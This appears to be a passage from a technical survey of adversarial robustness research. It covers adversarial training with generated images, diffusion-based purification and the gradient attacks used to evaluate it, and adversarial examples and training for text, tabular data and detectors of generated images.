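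| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The transformer has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench (94.78%). An ordinary transformer trained on the same images might be even more accurate, so robustness may still reduce clean accuracy.

Generated images were essential for the transformers. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under PGD when it trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 94.40% and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were generated.

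With this much data, a model can also gain clean accuracy while losing very little robustness. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/2, lowering the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21% and AutoAttack accuracy from 70.98% to 71.22%. The same change for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million generated images raised clean accuracy by 1.34 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.03 points. The two experiments used different networks as well as different amounts of data, so the network may account for part of the difference in results.

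On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues led RobustBench's list in April 2026, with 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. ViT-L/2, which is not on the list, reached 82.45% and 44.07%, a gain of 7.23 percentage points in clean accuracy but only 1.40 under AutoAttack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites strong ImageNet results from larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which suggests that model size helps on ImageNet too. Ordinary training on a very large dataset doesn't seem to be enough for robustness, since Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

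Diffusion models can also help in ways other than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets and settings.

### Attacks that change what the image shows

Part of the remaining robust error may be impossible to remove because some attacks change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, as when a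 horse had come to look like another animal. The rest showed no clear object.

If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images would raise that to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The attacks cause only part of the human error. The people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and their accuracy on the clean versions was 25% higher. If that means 25 percentage points, they got about 11% of the clean versions wrong. The attacks would then account for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of full accuracy, and small, unclear photographs would account for the rest.

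The human figure of 90% is close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict, but this may be a coincidence. The study had only three participants, and the attacks targeted the network. Attacks that targeted human vision might produce more invalid images, in which case the true limit would be lower. The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

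Invalid images also weaken the argument of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a network to be both accurate and robust. If a perturbation within the budget can make a horse look like another animal, some recognisable images of different classes are much closer together than the images those researchers measured.

Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images. Adversarial training then teaches the network to answer "horse" for a picture that people would call something else, which could lower its accuracy on clean images. In such a case, the harm would come from the perturbation moving the image towards another class, not from the image's distance from the manifold.

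## Moving inputs back toward the data before classifying them

An alternative to adversarial training is to move each input to a nearby point on the data manifold and give that point to an ordinary classifier. If the attack only added a component normal to the manifold, this would undo the attack without changing the weights that give the classifier its clean accuracy.

The linear classifier with the tilted boundary is the ideal case for this defense. Its data all lie on the horizontal axis, so setting $x_2$ to zero before classification doesn't change them, and clean accuracy stays at 100%. The attacker now has to move a point by 1 along that axis to get it misclassified, however strongly the boundary is tilted. For photographs, a generative model has to approximate the manifold, and the approach is called adversarial purification.

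### Early projection defences

MagNet, published in 2017, passed each input through an autoencoder trained on clean images. Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year by creating adversarial examples against their own autoencoders and transferring them to MagNet. PixelDefend shifted pixels towards values that were more probable under a generative model. Defense-GAN searched for the generator output closest to the input and classified that output.

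Such clean-up steps give an attacker no useful gradient, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the clean-up step normally, but computes gradients as if it were a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that PixelDefend has 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9% under this attack.

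They also tried newer generators on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. With NVAE, a strong autoencoder, clean accuracy was 99.43% and accuracy under the BPDA attack was zero. With an encoder that maps each face to a StyleGAN2 code, the figures were 93.95% and 75.00%. NVAE probably reproduced its input so closely that it also reproduced the adversarial perturbation.

### Adding noise and removing it

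Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model that has already been trained on clean images. It first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon.$$

The time $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps back to time 0, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is 0.1 and the denoising takes 100 steps. With $\alpha$ at about 0.90, the noise has a standard deviation, relative to the image, of about 43 on the 0–255 scale, while the attack changes each colour value by at most 8.

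Nie and colleagues argue that DiffPure's noise drowns out the attack, and they prove that the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images become steadily more alike as $t^*$ increases. This doesn't establish that the distributions are alike at $t^* = 0.1$, and for an individual image they are not. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17. The distributions of the noised clean and adversarial versions are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. The noise hides the perturbation in each pixel but not the pattern across the whole image, so DiffPure works only if the denoiser doesn't preserve that pattern.

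Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *ADBM*. To address it, they fine-tune the diffusion model on noised adversarial examples so that it learns to return the clean image. This reintroduces adversarial training, but applies it to the purifier.

### The choice of noise level

Adding more noise removes more of the adversarial perturbation but also more of the image. Li and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a faster sampler that denoises in five steps. The values in the noise column below follow from the model's standard noise schedule, and accuracies are in per cent.

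| $t^*$ | Noise (standard deviation, 0–255 scale) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43 | 92.38 | 42.16 |
| 0.11 | 48 | 91.21 | 43.75 |
| 0.12 | 52 | 91.01 | 44.53 |
| 0.13 | 57 | 89.84 | 47.85 |
| 0.14 | 61 | 89.45 | 48.43 |
| 0.15 | 66 | 87.89 | 49.02 |

Over this range, DiffPure gains about 1.5 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. But when Lee and Kim (2023) tested values up to 0.3 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, robust accuracy also fell beyond 0.2, because too little of the image was left to classify.

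Purification lowers the classifier's clean accuracy in these experiments, even though the classifier was never trained on adversarial examples. Without purification, a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 97.02%. At least in this defence, accuracy drops because purification removes detail that the classifier uses, so a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy doesn't require training on off-manifold points.

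Another purifier, GDMP, pulls the image back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. Lee and Kim found that this also preserves the adversarial perturbation. Without the pull, clean accuracy was 87.70% and robust accuracy was 38.44%. Pulling towards the input's pixel values changed these to 89.96% and 24.06%, and pulling towards its visual structure changed them to 93.75% and 6.88%. Under BPDA, all three versions had looked about equally robust, with robust accuracy of 74% to 76%.

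### Computing gradients through the purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs to work out how each input value affects the classifier's loss after purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to this: gradients that shrink or explode over the many purification steps, high memory use, and the randomness of purification.

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2 GB model can take up to 25 GB. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 500 GB. The noise is also random, so a gradient computed for one draw may not apply to the next. Attackers therefore average gradients over several draws, usually 20 per attack step, a technique called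 expectation over transformation.

There are several ways to deal with the memory problem:

- BPDA skips the purifier when it computes gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but not for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising one. It needs very little memory, but the solver's numerical errors distort the gradient.
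- Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same total noise in 20 larger steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. The attacker computes gradients on the short version and applies the perturbation to the full one.
- Checkpointing discards the intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. The gradient is exact, but the attack takes longer.

The next table shows how much the choice matters for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

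| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Purifier skipped | BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD | 45.83% |

Better gradients lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. With the same surrogate gradients, PGD was far stronger than AutoAttack, the standard tool for ordinary networks, so an AutoAttack score can greatly overstate the robustness of a randomised purifier. The surrogate has to stay close to the real process. When Lee and Kim shortened it from 20 steps to four, measured accuracy under attack rose from 46.84% to 62.93%.

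The last row may understate what exact gradients add. The first five rows are for WideResNet-28-10, but Li and colleagues' figure appears to be for the larger WideResNet-70-16, on which Lee and Kim had measured 51.13%. Doubling the number of attack steps or noise draws didn't lower the 45.83% by more than the variation between runs.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which predicts a clean colour for every pixel without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

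### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Exact attacks still take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' attack on the 100-step purifier runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image (200 attack steps × 20 noise draws × 100 denoising steps). *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weaker nine-step purifier. The attack processed 16 images a day on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 attack steps.

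That figure warrants caution. Two A100s running for two days would have covered 64 images, so 14.1% is probably nine of them. Randomness alone also lowers a worst-case score. If a purified image has a 2% chance of being misclassified on each pass and any error in 100 passes counts as a failure, the image fails 87% of the time.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients with less memory and describes purifiers as particularly vulnerable to attackers who have them. *NADD* (2026) still tests its defence with adjoint gradients where exact ones are too demanding to compute, so its robust accuracies are less certain than those from a full-gradient attack.

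Even with exact gradients, an attack may not have run for long enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on screenshots of web pages. Extending the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points for another, so the original attack had not converged against the second. With a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any page uniformly grey, accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Unless giving the same answer every time would score that well on these pages, the attack was still failing to find perturbations that work.

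### Comparison with adversarial training

An adversarially trained network is clearly more robust than the purifiers at the perturbation budget used to train it. Li and colleagues compared defences for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. They attacked the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack and the purifiers with their own exact-gradient PGD. ADBM is their fine-tuned purifier, and accuracies are in per cent.

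| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 50 million generated images | 93.25 | 70.72 | 28.98 | 8.48 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 |

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 28.5 points higher than DiffPure's against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher, but it does much worse than DiffPure against attacks in the other two norms. It was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, while DiffPure wasn't designed for any particular norm. Purification therefore has an advantage when the attacker's norm is unknown.

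On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim found a much smaller difference in robust accuracy. DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 71.48% clean accuracy and 38.71% robust accuracy, compared with 63.86% and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested. But they attacked the purifier for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so its robust accuracy may be too high.

Purifying the input of a network that is already robust can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining purification with adversarial training helped, but their attack used adjoint gradients. Under Lee and Kim's attack, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with purification at $t^* = 0.1$ and 52.97% at $t^* = 0.2$. Such a network already resists many of the perturbations that purification would remove, so purification helps little and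 still removes image content.

Purification also slows down every prediction. Nie and colleagues measured 0.055 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 GPU without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at $t^* = 0.1$, 190 times as long. Predictions took 93 times as long at $t^* = 0.05$ and 278 times as long at $t^* = 0.15$. Most of this extra time is avoidable. With the faster sampler, Li and colleagues reduced denoising to a single step and still got 91.80% clean and 41.41% robust accuracy, compared with 90.49% and 45.83% for the original 100 steps. Many of DiffPure's steps apparently made its robustness harder to evaluate without improving it much.

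### Attacks that survive projection

A perfect projection leaves every point on the manifold unchanged, so an adversarial example that lies on the manifold still fools the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found such examples among the images that a Defense-GAN generator can produce.

An attacker doesn't have to look for them specially. Suppose the manifold is flat, $P$ is the projection onto it, and the classifier's score is $g \cdot x$. With the projection in front, the score becomes

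$$g\cdot Px = (Pg)\cdot x,$$

so its gradient is $Pg$, the part of the original gradient that lies along the manifold. Following the gradient through the defence turns an ordinary attack into an on-manifold one. This makes the attack harder but not impossible. The tangent-space attack of Shamir and colleagues on CIFAR-10 needed a perturbation of length 1.87, slightly more than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows, so an exact projection would probably protect many images and leave others exposed.

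By contrast, purification removes almost all the effect of attacks that ignore the purifier. Nie and colleagues computed AutoAttack perturbations for the classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to zero. After purification at $t^* = 0.1$, its accuracy on the same attacked images was 89.58%, about the same as on purified clean images (89.02%). We would expect this result if the perturbations were almost entirely off-manifold, but a purifier that erased fine patterns could also produce it.

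The two results together suggest that attacks leave the manifold because that is the easiest way to fool an undefended network. When a purifier removes off-manifold perturbations, others within the same budget still work on about half of the images. A defence that assumes every attack is purely off-manifold will therefore look strong until someone attacks the purifier and classifier together.

Attacks that get through may still be off the manifold, because a diffusion purifier is not an exact projection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely restore the original input, and more often smooth the perturbation or redirect it. An attack could exploit this by steering the purifier towards a damaged image or one of another class. To test whether this is happening, researchers could show people the purified images that the classifier gets wrong. If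 people still saw a clear picture of the original class, the classifier would be at fault; otherwise, the purifier would be.

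## Text, tabular data and detectors of generated images

Any small change to a photograph's pixels gives another array of pixels, which an attacker can submit to the classifier. But most small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence give numbers that don't represent any sentence, and many small changes to a database record give a record that couldn't exist. A defender can train on these impossible inputs even though an attacker can't use them, so they provide a separate test of the claim that off-manifold training examples lower clean accuracy.

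### Why small embedding changes correspond to no sentence

A text classifier first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers. *PerturbScore* (2023) explains that one can add a continuous perturbation to the embeddings but not to the text itself. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes converting the altered embeddings back to text by replacing each with the nearest real word. Suppose "poor" has the embedding (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour, "weak", has (0.8, 0.6). They are 0.63 apart, so an attack that moves the embedding of "poor" by less than about 0.31 leaves the text unchanged.

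Texts are isolated points in embedding space and have no tangent directions, so the split into tangent and normal components is undefined for raw text. Attackers swap characters or whole words. With 50 candidates for each of ten words there are about $10^{17}$ combinations, so common attacks replace one word at a time, starting with the words that most affect the model's answer.

Some adversarial examples in text also have a cause that doesn't apply to small pixel changes. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) attributes them to words that go with one label in the training data by chance. If a word appears in three training reviews and the two labels are equally common, all three have the same label 25% of the time. Among 10,000 such words, about 2,500 would look like perfect predictors, and an attacker can replace a word in a review with a synonym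 from this group.

*Less is More* (2023) finds that about 90% of word-level attacks make the text's short word sequences rarer. Training on text altered to make these sequences rarer improved robustness about as much as training on gradient-based examples. Swapping in random synonyms may often make the sequences rarer too, because writers tend to choose the common phrase, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that attacks produce rare wording more often than random substitution does.

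### Off-manifold gradients in a text classifier

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, use the theory of untrained orthogonal weights to find the words behind a classifier's decision. They represent each IMDB film review as 500 words with 64 numbers per word, or 32,000 numbers in all. About 6,000 principal components hold nearly all the variance, which leaves some 26,000 off-manifold directions. (Part of this comes from the padding that fills up short reviews, and the 6,000-dimensional subspace still contains many points that correspond to no text.)

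If the off-manifold part of a gradient comes from random initial weights, it should differ between networks with different starting weights. Melamed and Caruana prove that, for two-layer networks, the cosine similarity between two such networks' off-manifold gradients is of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of off-manifold directions, or about 0.006 for $\ell = 26{,}000$. Their practical method compares gradients one word at a time, and random vectors of 64 numbers typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.1, so the test is less sharp than the theorem suggests.

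The method discards words with unusually large gradients and ranks the rest by how well their gradients agree across networks. In one negative review, neutral words had the largest gradients, while the method picked words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious script written in PowerShell, a Windows administration language, it picked the commands that decode and run downloaded text. These choices are sensible, but Melamed and Caruana judged single examples by eye and didn't measure robust accuracy. Ranking by agreement would also favour words that all the networks had learned to use, whether or not the data manifold is the reason.

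### Distance from natural sentence embeddings

Language models such as BERT condense a whole text into one vector, and these vectors can vary almost continuously. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) trained a generative model on the vectors of natural texts and measured how far other vectors lay from its outputs. On IMDB, reviews with some words replaced by random synonyms lay about as close as unmodified reviews, while adversarial reviews lay clearly farther. The random synonyms are a useful control, and Stutz and colleagues did not include such a control when they measured distances for images.

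However, part of the difference may result from the attack's success. The classifier's prediction depends only on this vector, so a successful attack has to move it across the decision boundary. Word-substitution attacks usually stop as soon as the prediction changes, which would leave the vector in the gap between the two classes, where natural reviews are rare. Random synonyms seldom change the prediction, so unmodified reviews that are difficult for the classifier would be a better comparison.

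Nguyen and Luu also built a defence that replaces each vector with a nearby output of the generative model before classification. The table compares this defence with two kinds of adversarial training on IMDB, with results in per cent. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT. TextFooler is an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, and here it could replace at most 10% of the words.

| Defence | BERT, clean | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
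|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.15 | 2.3 | 93.24 | 1.0 |
| ASCC | 88.48 | 12.4 | 92.62 | 13.5 |
| DNE | 89.97 | 23.0 | 94.20 | 26.9 |
| Projection | 92.17 | 44.2 | 93.26 | 66.8 |

Projection left clean accuracy unchanged, unlike the purification of photographs. The measured robust accuracy may be too high, because the attacks were general-purpose and had a limited number of queries. The projection also picks its candidates at random, which makes an attack's word-by-word search less reliable.

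ASCC and DNE provide more direct evidence about what lowers clean accuracy. Both train on weighted averages of synonyms' embeddings, such as 60% "poor" and 40% "weak", which do not correspond to any text. ASCC pushes the weights towards a single real word. DNE does not, and it also includes synonyms of synonyms, so its examples can lie farther from real text. Yet DNE had higher clean accuracy than ASCC for all nine combinations of dataset and language model. This is evidence against distance from real text being the cause of lost clean accuracy, but it is not a controlled test because the methods also differ in other ways.

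### Training on misspellings and synonyms

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares training on text far from natural language with training on text close to it. The first kind comes from an attack that misspells words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The second comes from TextFooler, which might produce "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

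They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, for one epoch on clean text and four on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PWWS, a different synonym attack that neither network was trained on.

| Training | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, PWWS | Tweets, clean | Tweets, PWWS | News, clean | News, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.68 | 12.22 | 81.04 | 18.45 | 89.6 | 32.37 |
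| Misspellings | 83.4 | 19.57 | 77.11 | 28.01 | 89.8 | 39.87 |
| Synonyms | 80.49 | 27.51 | 78.47 | 44.95 | 89.9 | 45.72 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by three to four points in two cases, though they call the effect negligible. The natural-looking examples caused the loss on film reviews, but on tweets the misspellings lowered accuracy slightly more than these did. Distance from natural language therefore doesn't predict the loss. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports that training on texts with replaced words gradually lowered clean accuracy on IMDB.

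Training on synonyms gave more robustness than training on misspellings on all three datasets, and extending the misspelling training to 20 epochs didn't eliminate the difference. Since both test attacks in the study use synonyms, this may only mean that training works best against the kind of attack it includes. A test on misspelled text could have favoured the network trained on misspellings.

### Records that cannot exist

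Tabular data have explicit rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of network traffic records, in which the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the number of bytes per connection. A record with 12 connections of 500 bytes each must have 6,000 bytes in total. A norm-bounded attack might change these values to 12.4, 497 and 6,030, but the number of connections must be whole, and 12.4 times 497 is about 6,163, not 6,030.

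The rule defines a two-dimensional surface in the space of the three numbers, so the normal direction is known exactly. A feasible record, meaning one that obeys every rule, may still be off the data manifold because it is unlike anything in the data. But if the data obey the rules exactly, an infeasible record is always off the manifold.

A table usually stores a category as a row of 0s with a single 1, but an attack may leave 0.9 in one position and 0.2 in another. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) repairs such records by setting the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0, and by rounding whole-number columns. Its tool also gives invalid examples less weight in its robustness score. As described, this penalty applies only beyond a certain distance from the original record, so an impossible record close to the original could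 still count in full.

An evaluation that ignores the rules is unreliable. *TabularBench* (2024) finds that ordinarily trained networks show no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to attacks that obey the rules. Classifiers can also be vulnerable to attacks that obey the rules. *CaFA* (2025) infers the rules from the data, repairs adversarial records to comply with them, and still often finds records that the classifier gets wrong.

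### Training on feasible and infeasible examples

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on traffic from botnets (computers under an attacker's control) and on Windows malware. For traffic, the infeasible attack was PGD, and none of its examples satisfied the rules. The feasible attack, FENCE, changes one value and then recalculates the values that depend on it. For example, if it raises the number of connections from 12 to 14, it also raises the total number of bytes to 7,000.

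For malware, the feasible attack was AIMED, which modifies the program file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. PGD changes only the classifier's input features. MoEvA2 also changes only features but keeps them within the written rules, though a working program with those features may not exist. Producing an example takes about 45 seconds with AIMED and 0.002 seconds with PGD.

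The table gives the results in per cent. For traffic, the clean figure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen botnet record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Training | Clean | Under feasible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| | PGD (infeasible) | 97.30 | 100 |
| | FENCE (feasible) | 96.61 | 100 |
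| Traffic, Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| | PGD (infeasible) | 63.52 | 100 |
| | FENCE (feasible) | 59.64 | 100 |
| Traffic, Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| | PGD (infeasible) | 78.75 | 100 |
| | FENCE (feasible) | 71.91 | 100 |
| Malware | Ordinary | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| | PGD (infeasible) | 90.60 | 76.83 |
| | MoEvA2 (obeys written rules) | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| | AIMED (feasible) | 91.20 | 95.24 |

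On all three traffic datasets, training on PGD's impossible records reduced clean performance less than training on FENCE's possible ones. The off-manifold explanation predicts the opposite. Perturbation size may be part of the reason, since PGD stopped as soon as it succeeded and its perturbations were about a quarter as long as FENCE's on Neris and Virut. On Rbot they were two-thirds as long, yet FENCE training still reduced clean performance by 3.9 points, while PGD training did not reduce it.

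The perfect scores under attack may not show that the network is robust. The attacks only disguised botnet traffic as normal traffic, so a network that labelled everything "botnet" would also score 100%. The area under the curve wouldn't rule this out, because it depends on how the network ranks records and not on the threshold it uses to classify them. A false-alarm rate would show how often the network labelled normal traffic as botnet traffic.

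PGD training worked for traffic because both attacks moved records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris data, both mainly changed the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39 and AIMED's perturbations were about 2,000 times as long, so the infeasible training examples covered almost none of what the feasible attack could do. MoEvA2's failure shows that training examples can obey the written rules and still not be useful.

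PGD training can also severely reduce clean accuracy on tabular data. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that the clean accuracy of TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, fell to 0.0% on one dataset and 0.2% on another. Clean accuracy also fell significantly for STG, another architecture, but remained stable for the rest. A score near zero suggests that training failed outright, because a network that had only lost useful information would do about as well as guessing. Since the effect depends so much on the architecture, infeasible examples can't be the whole cause.

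### Which results depend on continuous pixels

The geometric results for images, such as those about the angles between perturbations and the manifold, the tubes around the manifold and the small steps of PGD, apply only when an input can be changed slightly in any direction. For text, they apply only to embeddings, so they describe the network's representation of the text rather than anything an attacker can submit. For tables, they apply to numerical columns but not to categorical ones.

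The findings about training on images apply better to other kinds of data. On images, training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks, and vice versa. For text and malware, too, robustness depended on whether the training examples resembled the attack. How much clean accuracy fell also varied with the method and the size of the perturbation, and models could sometimes be trained on examples that could never occur without reducing it.

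### Detectors of generated images

A detector of generated images classifies a picture as a real photograph or the output of an image generator. Detectors often do well on images from the generator they were trained on and poorly on images from others. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with on-manifold adversarial training in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. The manifold here is the set of images that the generator can produce. Stutz and colleagues had earlier found that on-manifold adversarial training raised clean accuracy on simple images.

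Zhou and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. They kept the prompt and the generator fixed and adjusted the starting noise, for up to 100 steps, until the detector classified the image as real. The image is still generated, so its true label is still "fake". They made 6,000 such images, six for each of 1,000 prompts, and added them to the training set with that label.

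Their detector used CLIP with a simple classifier on top. Before the adversarial training, it averaged 79.19% accuracy on images from eight generators. Fine-tuning on the extra images with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, raised this to 94.63%. The same fine-tuning with pixel attacks reached only 81.76% to 83.49%. These averages include Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used in training. On the other seven generators, average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.2%.

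These figures measure generalisation, because nobody attacked the detector during the test. Zhou and colleagues measured robustness separately by repeating the noise attack, whose success rate fell from 75% to 25%. That result does not show whether the detector is robust to pixel attacks.

The large gain depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the images. Retraining only the final classifier gave an average of 84.07%, and retraining all of CLIP gave 84.98%. With a ResNet-50, the average rose from 70.18% to 74.13%, but accuracy on the training generator fell from 99.30% to 84.11%. So on-manifold examples can also lower accuracy on the original task.

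Zhou and colleagues argue that pixel attacks obscure the traces that generators leave in their images, while noise attacks preserve them. If so, staying on the manifold helps because those traces carry the information about the label. The comparison lacks a control with 6,000 ordinary images generated from the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the attack and how much from the extra generated images. The improved detector did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of generated images from varied sources mixed with real photographs. It recognised 90.17% of the real images but only 33.93% of the generated ones.
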